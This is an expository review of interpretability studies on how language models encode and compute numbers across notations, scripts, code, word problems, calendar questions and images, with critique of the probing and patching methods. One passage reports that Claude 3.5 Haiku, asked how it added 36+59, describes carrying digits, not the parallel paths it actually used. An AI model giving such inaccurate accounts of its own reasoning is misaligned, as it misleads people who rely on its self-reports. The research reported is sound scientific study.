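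The models' answers were less accurate than the classifier partly because some models did not do the task as intended. Llama-2 7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, the correct choice in the worked example. When *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* swapped the numbers in that example, Llama-2 switched to always choosing the first. More examples helped every model, but the open models stayed near chance when the numbers differed by less than about 7%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which the researchers could not probe, answered 94% of the questions correctly with one example.

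The models reportedly made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, which would suggest that their difficulty is in relating the two notations. This contrast may depend on the prompt, though, since Cacioli found that a related Mistral model performed at chance on pairs of ordinary numerals.

The last two columns come from an attempt to make the internal comparison more useful. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the models to give the right answer. The second version also trained them to make the comparison readable by a linear probe. This raised average accuracy over all seven models from 91.6% to 94.8%, although Llama 3.1 did slightly worse. Making the comparison easier for a probe to read therefore seems to improve the answers. But the researchers didn't change the encoded comparison while a model was answering, so the experiment doesn't show that the answer depends on the directions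 the probe found.

### From bare sums to written reasoning

Sun and colleagues tested whether probes trained on bare sums still work when the sum is one step in a longer solution. Their simplest error detector uses one probe to read the first digit that Gemma 2 2B is about to write and another to read the first digit of the correct sum, and it reports an error if the two disagree. Gemma gets only about 1% of three-digit additions wrong, so the researchers built a set with roughly as many wrong answers as right ones. Most of their detectors were more than 90% accurate on this set in the late layers.

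The longer solutions were to addition problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions, with the numbers replaced by random three-digit ones. In one problem, Sarah buys 771 pounds of rye flour, 611 of bread flour and 505 of chickpea flour, and already has 758 pounds of pastry flour. Gemma had to write every step as an equation in angle brackets. The detectors trained on bare sums were right about 85% of the time on these steps, nearly as often as detectors trained on the steps themselves. The results for Phi-3 agreed with those for Gemma in both settings.

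The two settings are similar because in both, Gemma wrote the calculation as an equation in brackets and the probes read the state at the equals sign. The main difference is the story and the earlier steps that come before the equation. The result shows that this additional text has little effect on the encoding of a sum that the model has already written as an equation.

When Gemma could reason in its own words, the best detector fell to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. Sun and colleagues also report how well the separate probes did here, after training on bare sums of numbers with three to five digits:

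| Probe | First digit the model is about to write | First digit of the correct sum |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (one direction per digit) | 87% | 64% |
| Small neural network | 85% | 69% |
| Circular | 66% | 49% |
| Single direction | 3% | 5% |

At least the first two probes still read the model's own answer quite well after the change. This is the easier task, because the model turns its final state into a digit along the same readout directions in every context. Accuracy on the correct sum drops more. About half of the model's answers in this set are wrong, so a probe that only read the model's answer would match the correct digit about 50% of the time. The neural network beats that baseline with 69%, but the circular probe reaches only 49%. On bare sums, all three probes scored above 90%.

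Sun and colleagues also used a detector to correct mistakes in the structured solutions. When the detector reported an error, they told Gemma that the step looked suspicious and asked it to redo the calculation. The detector caught 178 errors, and the best prompts corrected 11.8% of them without introducing errors into any of the 22 correct steps it flagged by mistake.

### Numerals in other scripts

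The number 36 is ३६ in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and ๓๖ in Thai. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) rewrote 336 arithmetic problems in 20 such scripts and gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. With the instructions still in English, accuracy dropped by roughly 66 to 87% on average. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the drop may differ in current ones.

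Reddy and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate the effect of each script separately from the effects of the operation, the number of tokens per digit and the wording of the prompt. They left out Gemini and five scripts in which the models were often wrong every time. The estimates are changes in the odds of a correct answer. The last column below converts them into accuracy for a problem that a model would solve 90% of the time in ordinary digits:

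| Script | Share of digits in training text | Estimated effect (log odds) | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perso-Arabic | 12.2% | −1.29 | 71% |
| Devanagari | 9.1% | −2.00 | 55% |
| Khmer | 0.7% | −2.01 | 55% |
| Tamil | 0.1% | −3.41 | 23% |
| Chinese | 0.3% | −3.54 | 21% |

Accuracy tends to be lower for rarer scripts, but rarity isn't the only factor. Accuracy is as high for Khmer as for Devanagari, even though Khmer digits are far less common. Accuracy is also lower for scripts that need more tokens per digit, a pattern the table doesn't show.

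A model that gets problems with ३६ wrong may still represent it in the same way as 36, because the error could arise at another stage. The model might not reliably identify which digit a rare symbol stands for, or it might compute the right result and then fail to write it in rare symbols. Reddy and colleagues used a fairly high sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, partly to help the models produce such symbols. The cross-notation comparisons and Sun and colleagues' sums also show that a correct result can be readable inside a model that gives the wrong answer.

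All four models correctly converted every Devanagari number in a test of 30 into ordinary digits. This does not show that they represent a number the same way in both notations, because a model can convert १७२९ to 1729 one symbol at a time, without representing the number's size or anything else it would need for a calculation.

The effects of different prompts don't show whether models represent a number the same way in both scripts either. Naming the script made no noticeable difference. Writing the operation in a matching language helped, and adding a list that matched each digit to its ordinary equivalent helped most. A model with such a list could convert the operands and then calculate as usual, in which case the later stages would be the same in both scripts only because the prompt had supplied a translation.

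Changing only a number's punctuation can also affect accuracy. The models mostly coped with 922.436,38 in place of 922,436.38 when they could answer in any format. They were much less accurate when they had to keep the unusual format in the answer, but two examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 20 to 60%. This suggests that the models had trouble producing the format rather than understanding the number. Reddy and colleagues also note that groups of digits separated by full stops in the training text often come from internet addresses, where the numbers aren't added together.

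Testing the encoding itself would require access to a model's internal state. Researchers could fit a probe on ordinary digits in Llama 3.3 70B and apply it unchanged to Devanagari digits. They could then replace the state for ३६ (36) with the state for 59 and check whether the answer changes to match 59. If the probe and the replacement both worked on problems that the model gets wrong, the encoding would be shared despite the drop in accuracy.

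### Comparing numbers in different models

Models that answer equally well may still process the numbers differently. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied six models that answer questions like "Is 1923 > 1987?" with at least 98% accuracy. They swapped the two numbers to reverse the correct answer, then patched the output of one attention head at a time from the "yes" version into the "no" version. A score of 1 means the patch fully restores the preference for "yes", and 0 means it has no effect.

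| Model | Layers | Layer of the strongest head | Strongest head | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 42 | 25 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

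Qwen2.5-3B uses the same heads for numbers of different lengths. Heads 5 and 7 in layer 24 were the two strongest for numbers with two, four and eight digits, and their scores were higher for longer numbers. The two main directions of variation in the residual stream separated "yes" cases from "no" cases after layer 24 but not before it. Adding the main direction of either head's output to the model's state shifted the answer steadily and often reversed it.

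Bhardia and colleagues found a similar arrangement in the other Qwen models, always between 60 and 67% of the way through the layers. In Llama 3 and Gemma 2, the "yes" and "no" cases were already separate before the strongest head, by layer 13 in Llama and starting around layer 18 in Gemma. The researchers conclude that these two models compute the comparison earlier and spread it over more components, so models can be equally accurate without using the same mechanism.

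The scores support this for Gemma, where no head stands out, but not really for Llama. Llama's strongest head is about two and a half times as strong as the next, a clearer lead than in any of the Qwen models. The case for Llama therefore rests on the early separation. But Bhardia and colleagues looked for separation only along the two directions in which the states vary most. A Qwen model could represent the comparison just as early along a direction in which the states vary less, which their method would miss but a trained probe might find.

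Llama and Gemma are the two largest of the six models and the only ones that the study lists as instruction-tuned, so size or instruction tuning, rather than model family, may explain why they differ from Qwen. All six models responded to patches at the first digit of each number, but this is almost inevitable in this task. Two random four-digit numbers have different first digits in eight cases out of nine, and then the first digits alone decide the answer.

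## The same calculation in equations, word problems, code and calendars

Even if a model stores 36 the same way in an equation and a story, it could use different neurons to add 59. Researchers have looked for the neurons and connections that matter for the addition in each wording. They have also moved activity from one wording into another to see whether the rest of the model can use it.

### One feature in sums, citations and tables

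Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59 along two paths at once. On the approximate path, features for adding something near 57 contribute to a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The exact path uses only the last digits. A feature for the 9 at the end of 59 contributes to a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

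The same features are active when a user asks "What is 36+59?" in a conversation and requests a one-word answer. If the user then asks how the model got 95, it describes the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1, rather than the two paths it used.

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. One is a citation of the journal *Polymer* that gives the volume number, 36, and the page before the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the last digit again comes from 9 + 6. In a table of astronomical measurements, the feature is active where the model has to predict the minute an observation ends. The observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so 45 is a good guess. The feature is also active in a table of monthly costs that rise by roughly $9,000, from $26,880 to $35,820, probably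 because 26 + 9 is 35.

Anthropic's researchers checked whether the model uses the feature to predict the year in the citation. Suppressing the feature had little direct effect on the predicted year, but it changed the prediction indirectly by affecting the features for the sum. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the year from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8, as 18 does. Other features known from plain sums also contributed to the prediction, as did features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

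This is good evidence that Claude uses the same addition step in very different texts. But the examples came from a search for texts in which the feature is active, so they can't show how often Claude adds numbers without it. It is also unclear how Claude recognises that a citation requires addition, and how it determines which numbers to add.

A model can use the same sum as its answer or as an input to another step, depending on whether the calculation continues. Claude completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Its features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9 by default, but when there are signs of a further step, later features also activate and use the 9 as an intermediate result.

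### Shared neurons in equations, code and word problems

The format of a calculation can strongly affect whether a model gets it right. Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama models 2,520 multiplications with results of at most three digits. Llama 3 8B solved 75% of them as equations, 97% as Python code and 65% as word problems. The much smaller Llama 3.2 1B solved 21%, 73% and 48%, respectively.

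Separate neurons for each format could explain such differences. Naganna and colleagues looked for them using only problems that the model solved, which can make formats look more alike than they are. They started with the onset layer, here the first layer where a linear probe at the last token identifies the exact answer in more than half of the test problems. They trained a separate probe for each format on all four operations together.

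| Model | Layers | Onset layer in all three formats | Best accuracy, equations | Best accuracy, code | Best accuracy, word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 19 | 92% | 97% | 93% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 18 | 89% | 96% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 14 | 73% | 78% | 70% |

Within each model, the answer became readable at the same layer in every format, though not necessarily along the same directions. This match is less informative for the 1B model than for the 8B model, because in the 1B model the answer becomes readable so close to the output that the layer could vary little between formats.

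Mamidanna and colleagues' reduced version of Llama 3 8B could solve bare sums but failed on word problems and code. The formats may therefore need different connections to bring the relevant information together and still produce a readable answer at the same depth.

Naganna and colleagues then looked for important neurons at the last token, from layer 16 upwards in the 8B model. A quick approximation based on gradients gave them 2,000 candidates in each layer. They patched these one at a time and kept the 200 with the largest effects, repeating the search for every format and operation. The number of neurons that were important in all three formats was 784 for addition, 803 for subtraction, 733 for multiplication and 768 for division.

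When each list contained 200 neurons from each of 16 layers, or 3,200 in total, about a quarter of the neurons were on every format's list. Three random lists of that length would share less than one neuron on average. The overlap was greatest when the researchers kept only the 50 to 100 neurons with the largest effects in each layer, and it declined as they added more.

Two further tests examined what the shared neurons do. In the keep-only test, Naganna and colleagues replaced all other MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards with their average activations. In the knockout test, they replaced only the shared neurons. Attention and the earlier layers stayed intact in both. They measured the outcome as

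n = logit of the correct answer / highest logit

faithfulness = (n_test − n_min) / (n_full − n_min)

where n_full comes from the normal model and n_min from a model in which averages replace every attention head and MLP neuron.

For addition and subtraction, the shared neurons alone came close to full faithfulness when the lists contained about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Faithfulness rose more gradually for multiplication and division. Knocking out the shared neurons quickly reduced faithfulness, while knocking out the same number of random neurons had little effect.

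But high faithfulness doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If the correct token has a logit of 18 and a wrong one has 20, the model answers wrongly, yet n is 18/20 = 0.9. With an n_min of 0.5 and an n_full of 1, faithfulness is still (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 80%.

Random neurons are also a weak baseline, because the shared neurons come from lists of the most influential ones. A stricter test would compare the shared neurons with equally influential neurons that matter in only one format. If knocking those out hurt performance as much, the shared neurons would be only part of what each format needs.

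### Whether shared neurons keep their role

A neuron can matter in all three formats and still respond to something different in each. Naganna and colleagues therefore labelled the shared neurons separately in each format, using Nikankin and colleagues' heuristic labels, such as result ranges and remainders. A neuron can have several labels, so the table gives the share of labelled neurons whose full set of labels is the same in all three formats. The chance level comes from shuffling the labels among the neurons.

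| Operation | Llama 3 8B | Chance level for the 8B model | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% | 44.3% | 36.0% |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.5% | 7.9% |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% | 18.5% | 6.0% |

The average for the 8B model is 30.6%, far above chance but well below the consistency claimed in the paper's abstract. The exact-match test is strict: a neuron with three labels in two formats but only two of those labels in the third counts as a mismatch. A less strict measure, the Jaccard overlap between a neuron's labels in two formats, averages 0.75. But some labels are so common that they often match by chance. For multiplication, the overlap was 0.76 with the real labels and 0.57 after shuffling.

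Some of the disagreement may come from the labelling procedure. Labelling the same neurons on two different samples of equations would show how often a neuron keeps its labels when the format doesn't change. Without that figure, it is hard to say how much of the remaining 70% reflects a real change of role.

For addition in the 8B model, 75 to 81% of the labels, depending on the format, describe the result rather than the operands. A neuron that responds to sums with a 6 in the tens place might help calculate that digit, or it might respond to a sum that other neurons have already calculated. This ambiguity affects how the transfer experiment should be interpreted.

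### What a transferred activation carries

In that experiment, Naganna and colleagues tried to correct the model's mistakes. They took calculations that it solved as code or as a word problem but got wrong as an equation, up to 600 for each combination of format and operation. At the last token of the equation, they replaced the activations of the shared neurons with those from the version it had solved.

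In the 8B model, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions with lists of about 50 neurons per layer. It corrected 80 to 85% of the failed multiplications. For division, about 90% of the transfers from word problems succeeded, while transfers from code were less stable and worked less well with longer lists. Replacing random neurons corrected almost nothing. The researchers conclude that a calculation fails in one format because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, rather than because the model uses a different circuit.

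The donor had the same operands as the failed equation, though, so it also had the right answer. Suppose the model answers 94 to 36 + 59 as an equation and 95 to the same sum in code. The researchers copied activations from layer 16 upwards, which includes the layers where the answer is readable (19 onwards). If the model had reached 95 in code with neurons it never uses for equations, and the shared neurons only converted a finished result into a token, the transfer would still correct the answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the formats share the last steps before the output, but much weaker evidence about how the model reaches the result in each format.

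The distinction between wrong activations and a different circuit is also not entirely clear. If an earlier layer passes on a wrong digit, the shared neurons will have wrong activations, and correcting them would repair the answer even though the error began in the earlier layer.

Naganna and colleagues define a control with mismatched donors, which have the same operation but different operands, but their discussion of the results covers only matched donors and random neurons. If 12 + 30 in code were the donor for the equation 36 + 59, frequent answers of 42 would show directly that the activations carry the donor's answer. Failure to produce 95 would be weaker evidence, because there is no reason to expect activations from 12 + 30 to help with 36 + 59.

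A better way to avoid copying the answer is to transfer only a change of operation. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the integers from 0 to 15, the letters from a to p and strings of four binary digits. The operations were next, previous and mirror image. One test has the form

new state = h(next letter after i) + [h(previous number before 3) − h(next number after 3)]

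Each h is the residual stream just before the answer. The difference in brackets should contain what distinguishes "previous" from "next". If the model can also use this difference for letters, its answer should move from j towards the letter h, which comes before i. The donor prompts' own answers, 2 and 4, correspond to c and e, so copying them could not move the answer towards h.

Shan defined 36 combinations of prompt wording, symbol types and operations in advance. Only one passed two separate rounds of testing: the change from "next" to "previous" transferred between integers and letters, in one wording of the prompt. It had a larger effect than the change to a wrong operation or random directions of the same length. But only 12 combinations qualified for the intervention in one round and six in the other, because the model often couldn't do the tasks reliably enough. The result shows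 that such a transfer is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

### From August to 14 to February

*Arithmetic in the Wild* goes further by testing the same sum in tasks that have different kinds of answer. It gives Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?", with similar ones about weekdays and 24-hour times, and compares them with bare sums such as "6+8=".

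Earlier research had shown that language models represent the months on a circle with twelve positions. Llama could therefore find the month six months after August by moving six positions round the circle. It could also convert August to the number 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

The model's mistakes suggest that it converts a number into a month. Llama got every question right when the starting month's number plus the months added came to at most 12, but only 55% of the others. For sums from 25 to 36, accuracy was about 31%. On a circle, which has no beginning or end, four months after November should be as easy as four months after January. The model also did worse when asked for the modular arithmetic explicitly, as in "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?"

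The circle of months is readable at the month's own token, but at the last token a probe for it worked reliably only from layers 22 to 25. By then the answer had been there for several layers. The probe used only the five main directions of variation, so it could have missed a circle in other directions.

To locate the calculation, the researchers learned separate causal subspaces for the starting point, the amount to add and the result. For example, swapping the amount from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday" should produce Saturday, two days after Thursday. The table gives the success rates for swapping the operands just before the MLP of layer 18 and the result just after it.

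| Task | Starting point | Amount to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Bare sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

In the calendar and clock tasks, the operands are clearly separable before this MLP, and swapping them works much less well afterwards, so the same MLP seems to combine them in each task. Bare sums differ in that the two operands are harder to separate even before the MLP.

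The researchers then transferred the result from one task to another, using the learned subspaces of both. If they moved the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, a successful transfer would make the model answer February, whatever the question was. Transfers worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they worked about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention.

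In the opposite direction, transferring the state from "six months after August" into a bare sum made the model answer 14, not February. Two months after July and ten months after November are both September, but they produced 9 and 21, so the transferred state cannot have contained only the final answer. The matched donors in Naganna and colleagues' experiment could not rule out that possibility.

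This worked for more than 60% of the questions about months, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14, possibly because the sums in the calendar tasks are always small and don't require it to represent the hundreds.

The transfer also showed where some of the mistakes arise. Llama gets questions like "What month is twenty months after October?" wrong (the answer is June). Moving its internal result into a plain addition problem revealed the correct total, 30 in this example, in 63% of such cases. Each time, Llama had done the addition but failed to convert the total into a month.

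Weekdays fit less neatly, because the numbers that came out of weekday questions were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. The same shift predicted the model's answers reasonably well when the researchers applied it to transfers in the other direction. In another experiment, however, they got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They say they don't know how the model numbers the days. Hours are a less demanding test because a time such as 18:00 already contains a number token.

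### The same 28 neurons

*Arithmetic in the Wild* also traces the shared step to individual neurons. The 28 neurons in layer 18 that compute bare sums include all 16 neurons that met the same criterion for months, all 15 for weekdays and 25 of the 26 for hours. Removing the 28 reduced accuracy on bare sums from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other MLP neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%, mostly because of mistakes with large operands.

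In calendar questions, these neurons respond to the usual periods for decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, and not to 7 or 12. For August plus six months, the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 would handle these additions:

8 + 6 → 0 + 0 = 0 (remainder after division by 2)

8 + 6 → 3 + 1 = 4 (remainder after division by 5)

8 + 6 → 14 → 4 (remainder after division by 10)

Two of the neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. When the researchers removed only these two, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours. Losing the odd–even distinction should cause this shift, which would be hard to explain if the model simply rotated a circle of months.

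The form of the neurons' inputs differs between tasks, though. In the calendar and clock tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons multiply a value from the starting point by a value from the amount to add. One neuron, for example, combines a value that responds to hours divisible by 5 with one that responds to amounts such as 6 and 11. In bare sums, both values depend on both operands in all 28 neurons. So although the neurons and their outputs are largely the same across tasks, the operands are mixed to different extents before they reach the neurons.

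Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the same research, suggests that training encourages this kind of reuse because a network has a limited number of parameters. It also presents the steering experiments as proof that the model computes with circles. In these experiments, the researchers moved the sum to another position on greatly enlarged circles. But the steering largely failed in the question about three months after January, though it worked for most target months in the question about seven months after January.

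The transfers between tasks and the neuron removals are therefore stronger evidence for shared addition than the steering. Both cover only one model and questions that ask what comes after a given time. *Arithmetic in the Wild* doesn't cover questions such as which month is four months before July, or explain how the later layers turn 14 into February.

### Working out what to calculate

Before a model can use any shared neurons on a word problem, it has to work out which numbers to combine and how. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this step, called abstract formulation, separately from computation. For a story in which John has 36 cookies and Jane has 59, the abstract formulation is the expression 36 + 59, and the computation is finding 95.

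Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models were tested on two collections of school maths problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. When the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, calculation limited their accuracy far more than formulation, which means working out what to calculate. Writing out the reasoning helped mainly with the calculation.

Based on patching experiments, Cheng and colleagues propose that models first form the abstract problem and then compute the answer, all in a single pass through the layers. They found that these abstractions can be transferred between problems and combined. This order would explain why an equation and a story can share late neurons even though the story needs additional connections earlier on. Those connections would form the problem before the late neurons solve it.

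Llama 3 8B solved 97% of multiplications when they were written as code but only 75% when they were written as equations. Both formats state the operation outright, so the need to infer the operation can't explain all the differences between formats. The surrounding text must also affect the calculation in some other way.

### Calculation and language

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compares calculations in different wordings with tasks that involve the same text but no calculation. It also includes purely linguistic tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are", and tests five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3.

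Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and whole MLPs, which are coarser units than the single neurons in the other experiments. For each task, they estimated the effect of every connection and kept the 2.5% with the largest effects. They then tested whether the circuit for one task would also work for another task.

Take the calculation 2 * 12 + 3, which gives 27. The connections in the circuit carry their normal activations, while all others carry activations from a different problem, such as 13 − 4 + 9, which gives 18. If m is the logit of 27 minus the logit of 18, the score is

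F = (m_circuit − m_other) / (m_normal − m_other)

where m_normal comes from an ordinary run on the first problem and m_other from an ordinary run on the second. F is 1 if the circuit fully preserves the model's preference for 27, and 0 if it preserves none of it. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B. Each row is a circuit, and each column is the task on which it was tested.

| Circuit found for | Calculation in numerals | Calculation in words | Word problems | Spelling out a calculation | "Is" or "are" |
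|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation in numerals | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Calculation in words | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Word problems | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| Spelling out a calculation | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| "Is" or "are" | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.60 |

Changing "2 * 12 + 3" to "two times twelve plus three" makes little difference. On calculations written in words, the circuit found for numerals scores 0.48, close to the 0.51 of the circuit found for words. The opposite transfer works nearly as well, and the three Qwen3 models give similar results. Gemma 2 2B is less consistent, since its circuit for words scores only 0.26 on numerals, compared with 0.41 for its circuit for numerals.

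The spelling-out task uses the same text as the calculation in numerals, but the model only has to rewrite it in words. On this task, the calculation circuit scores less than half as high as the spelling-out circuit. Kisako and colleagues conclude that a circuit depends more on the ability a task requires than on the input.

The separation is weaker in the other direction. The spelling-out circuit scores 0.41 on calculations in numerals, about 70% of what the calculation circuit achieves, or 80% in Qwen3-8B. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a fixed-size circuit includes connections that spelling out doesn't need. When they used the smallest circuit that scored 0.85 on its own task, the transfer was weaker. Some overlap is also natural because they scored only the first token of each answer. To write the "two" in "two times twelve plus three", a model has to find the first operand, which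 it also needs for the calculation.

The results for word problems are hard to interpret. In Llama, the spelling-out circuit supports them better than the calculating circuit, although spelling out involves no arithmetic. Llama solved only 11% of these problems, which often need several steps, and Qwen3-8B solved 37%. The circuits therefore mostly reflect a preference for the right answer over one particular wrong answer rather than a successful solution. Naganna and colleagues' one-step stories test more clearly whether wording changes the calculation.

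Arithmetic and language used largely separate circuits, though the separation was again stronger in one direction. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for calculations in numerals scored between −0.01 and 0.07 on the linguistic tasks of verb agreement, pronoun choice and naming a category. The circuits for those tasks scored between 0.23 and 0.29 on calculations, compared with 0.60 for the calculation circuit itself. Testing circuits made of random connections would help to show how much of the language circuits' score on calculations comes from general-purpose parts of the network that almost any circuit includes.

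Kisako and colleagues also asked models which part of an expression to calculate first, such as 2 * 5 in 6 + 2 * 5. A model that calculated step by step would need to identify this part before starting. But in Qwen3-8B, the circuit for answering this question scored only 0.24 on calculations, no higher than the circuit for choosing between "is" and "are". The researchers suggest that models may process several terms at once instead of first working out the order of operations.

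## The same result reached by different operations, tasks and images

Both 17 + 35 and 91 − 39 equal 52, whether the model receives them as text or as a picture. The same neurons in late layers may help produce the answer each time, but the model could still store 52 along different directions. Two groups of researchers argued in 2026 that the directions do change, while the distances between numbers stay much the same. Both groups compared vectors, and one also altered them and recorded the model's answers.

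### The numbers from 1 to 9

Hu and colleagues put the numbers from 1 to 9 into short sentences, five for each task. "I have a total of 3 apples" is about quantity, "A number bigger than two is three" is about comparison, and "The number after two is three" is about order. Other sentences covered addition, multiplication, odd and even numbers, and primes. The researchers wrote the numbers both as digits and as words. From each of four models, they took the vector at the number's token three quarters of the way through its layers. The models were the older BERT and GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-Math, which has extra training on mathematics.

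On a two-dimensional map, these vectors formed a separate cluster for each task, with the numbers in order inside each cluster. Digits and number words lay in separate regions with similar layouts. Measures that use the full vectors are more informative than such a map.

Subspace overlap measures whether two tasks vary along the same directions:

overlap(A ← B) = Σ Var(X_B · vᵢ) / Var(X_B)

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the main directions of variation in task A, and X_B contains the vectors from task B. An overlap of 1 means A's directions capture everything that varies in B. In Qwen2.5-Math, most pairs of tasks scored below 0.2. Sentences about the next number and the previous number overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42.

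Canonical correlation analysis finds a combination of coordinates in task A and another in task B that correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The result doesn't depend on whether the two tasks use the same directions. The average correlation was typically 0.80 to 0.90. Procrustes analysis also aligned the tasks far better than it aligned shuffled numbers. We would expect low overlap and good alignment if the tasks shared a geometry but not directions.

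The Procrustes result is the strongest of the three because it is the only one with a shuffled baseline. But a rotation will align nine numbers fairly well whenever neighbouring numbers have similar vectors in both tasks, and shuffling destroys that order. The result therefore mainly shows that the tasks preserve the order and rough spacing of the numbers. Each digit's vectors also start from the same token embedding in both tasks, which may add to their similarity.

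The canonical correlations are harder to interpret, because nine numbers in five sentences give only 45 vectors per task. If each task is reduced to k components, two unrelated sets of 45 vectors have an average squared correlation of about k/44. This is equivalent to a correlation of 0.67 with 20 components and 0.83 with 30. Hu and colleagues don't give k, so it is unclear how far their values exceed chance. In a later study of about a thousand ordinary words, *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, the same three researchers (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) dealt with this problem by shuffling the data 200 times and counting only the similarity above the level that shuffled data could reach.

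Wording could also explain the low overlaps. The vectors for a task vary with the sentence as well as the number, so different wording can lower the overlap even if the numbers lie along the same directions. The overlaps are still higher than chance, since 20 random directions in a residual stream of several thousand dimensions would capture less than 1% of the variance. The tasks seem to share some directions but not most of them.

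Hu and colleagues also report that in Qwen2.5-Math, the direction separating odd from even numbers is at 88.8° to the direction for size, while the direction separating primes from composites is at 68.8°. The choice of numbers may explain much of this difference. From 1 to 9, the odd numbers and the even numbers both average 5, so on a linear scale the difference between the two groups has no size component. The primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75, so the difference between those groups does have one. A sentence such as "The set of odd numbers includes three" also names the category before the number, so the separation could come partly from the word "odd".

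Hu and colleagues didn't test whether the models use this geometry.

### Four routes to one answer

Juan and colleagues gave Gemma 4 12B additions and subtractions whose operands and results ranged from 0 to 99, which makes 5,050 problems for each operation. The model received each problem either as text or as an image of black numerals on a white background, and had to answer with the number alone, without any written reasoning.

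For each of the four combinations of format and operation, they learned a causal subspace at the last token before the answer, after layer 43 of 48. They chose 22 dimensions because this was the smallest number they tried that kept at least 90% of a 32-dimensional subspace's success rate. Replacing the 22 coordinates with the donor's made the model write the donor's complete answer in 83% of cases for text addition, 86% for text subtraction, 75% for image addition and 69% for image subtraction.

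They then used each subspace, unchanged, for swaps in the other combinations. Recovery, relative to the destination's own subspace, averaged 77.3% when only the operation changed, 53.2% when only the format changed, and about 38% when both changed. Changing from text to an image affects the directions more than changing from addition to subtraction. Juan and colleagues conclude that the formats don't share directions, though the 53.2% recovery suggests that they share some.

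### Rotating text onto images

To find out whether a rotation accounts for the rest, Juan and colleagues compared changes in the coordinates instead of the coordinates themselves. Changing a result from 52 to 71 changes the 22 coordinates by some amount Δz in text and by another in images. They looked for the rotation Q and the scale α that best satisfy

Δz_image ≈ α · Q · Δz_text

over many such changes, then tested the fitted map on problems they had left out. The table gives the recovery for each transfer that keeps the operation the same:

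| Transfer | Direct reuse | Rotation | Rotation and scale | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image, addition | 30% | 53% | 79% | 89% |
| Text to image, subtraction | 53% | 81% | 98% | 99% |
| Image to text, addition | 60% | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| Image to text, subtraction | 69% | 83% | 93% | 97% |
| Average | 53.2% | 71.8% | 91.4% | 96.3% |

An unrestricted linear map, which can stretch and shear the space, does only five points better on average than a rotation with a single scale, which is good evidence for shared geometry. The match depends on most of the directions rather than a few dominant ones, since the researchers needed 16 to 19 of the 22 to reach 95% of the effect.

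The rotation accounts for only part of the improvement from 53.2% to 91.4%. Direct reuse makes swaps in images along the subspace learned from text, whereas the rotated version inserts the change into the subspace learned from images. The rotated version therefore starts with the right 22 dimensions, and only the orientation within them has to be found. The orientation still matters, because a random rotation within the correct subspace recovered almost nothing.

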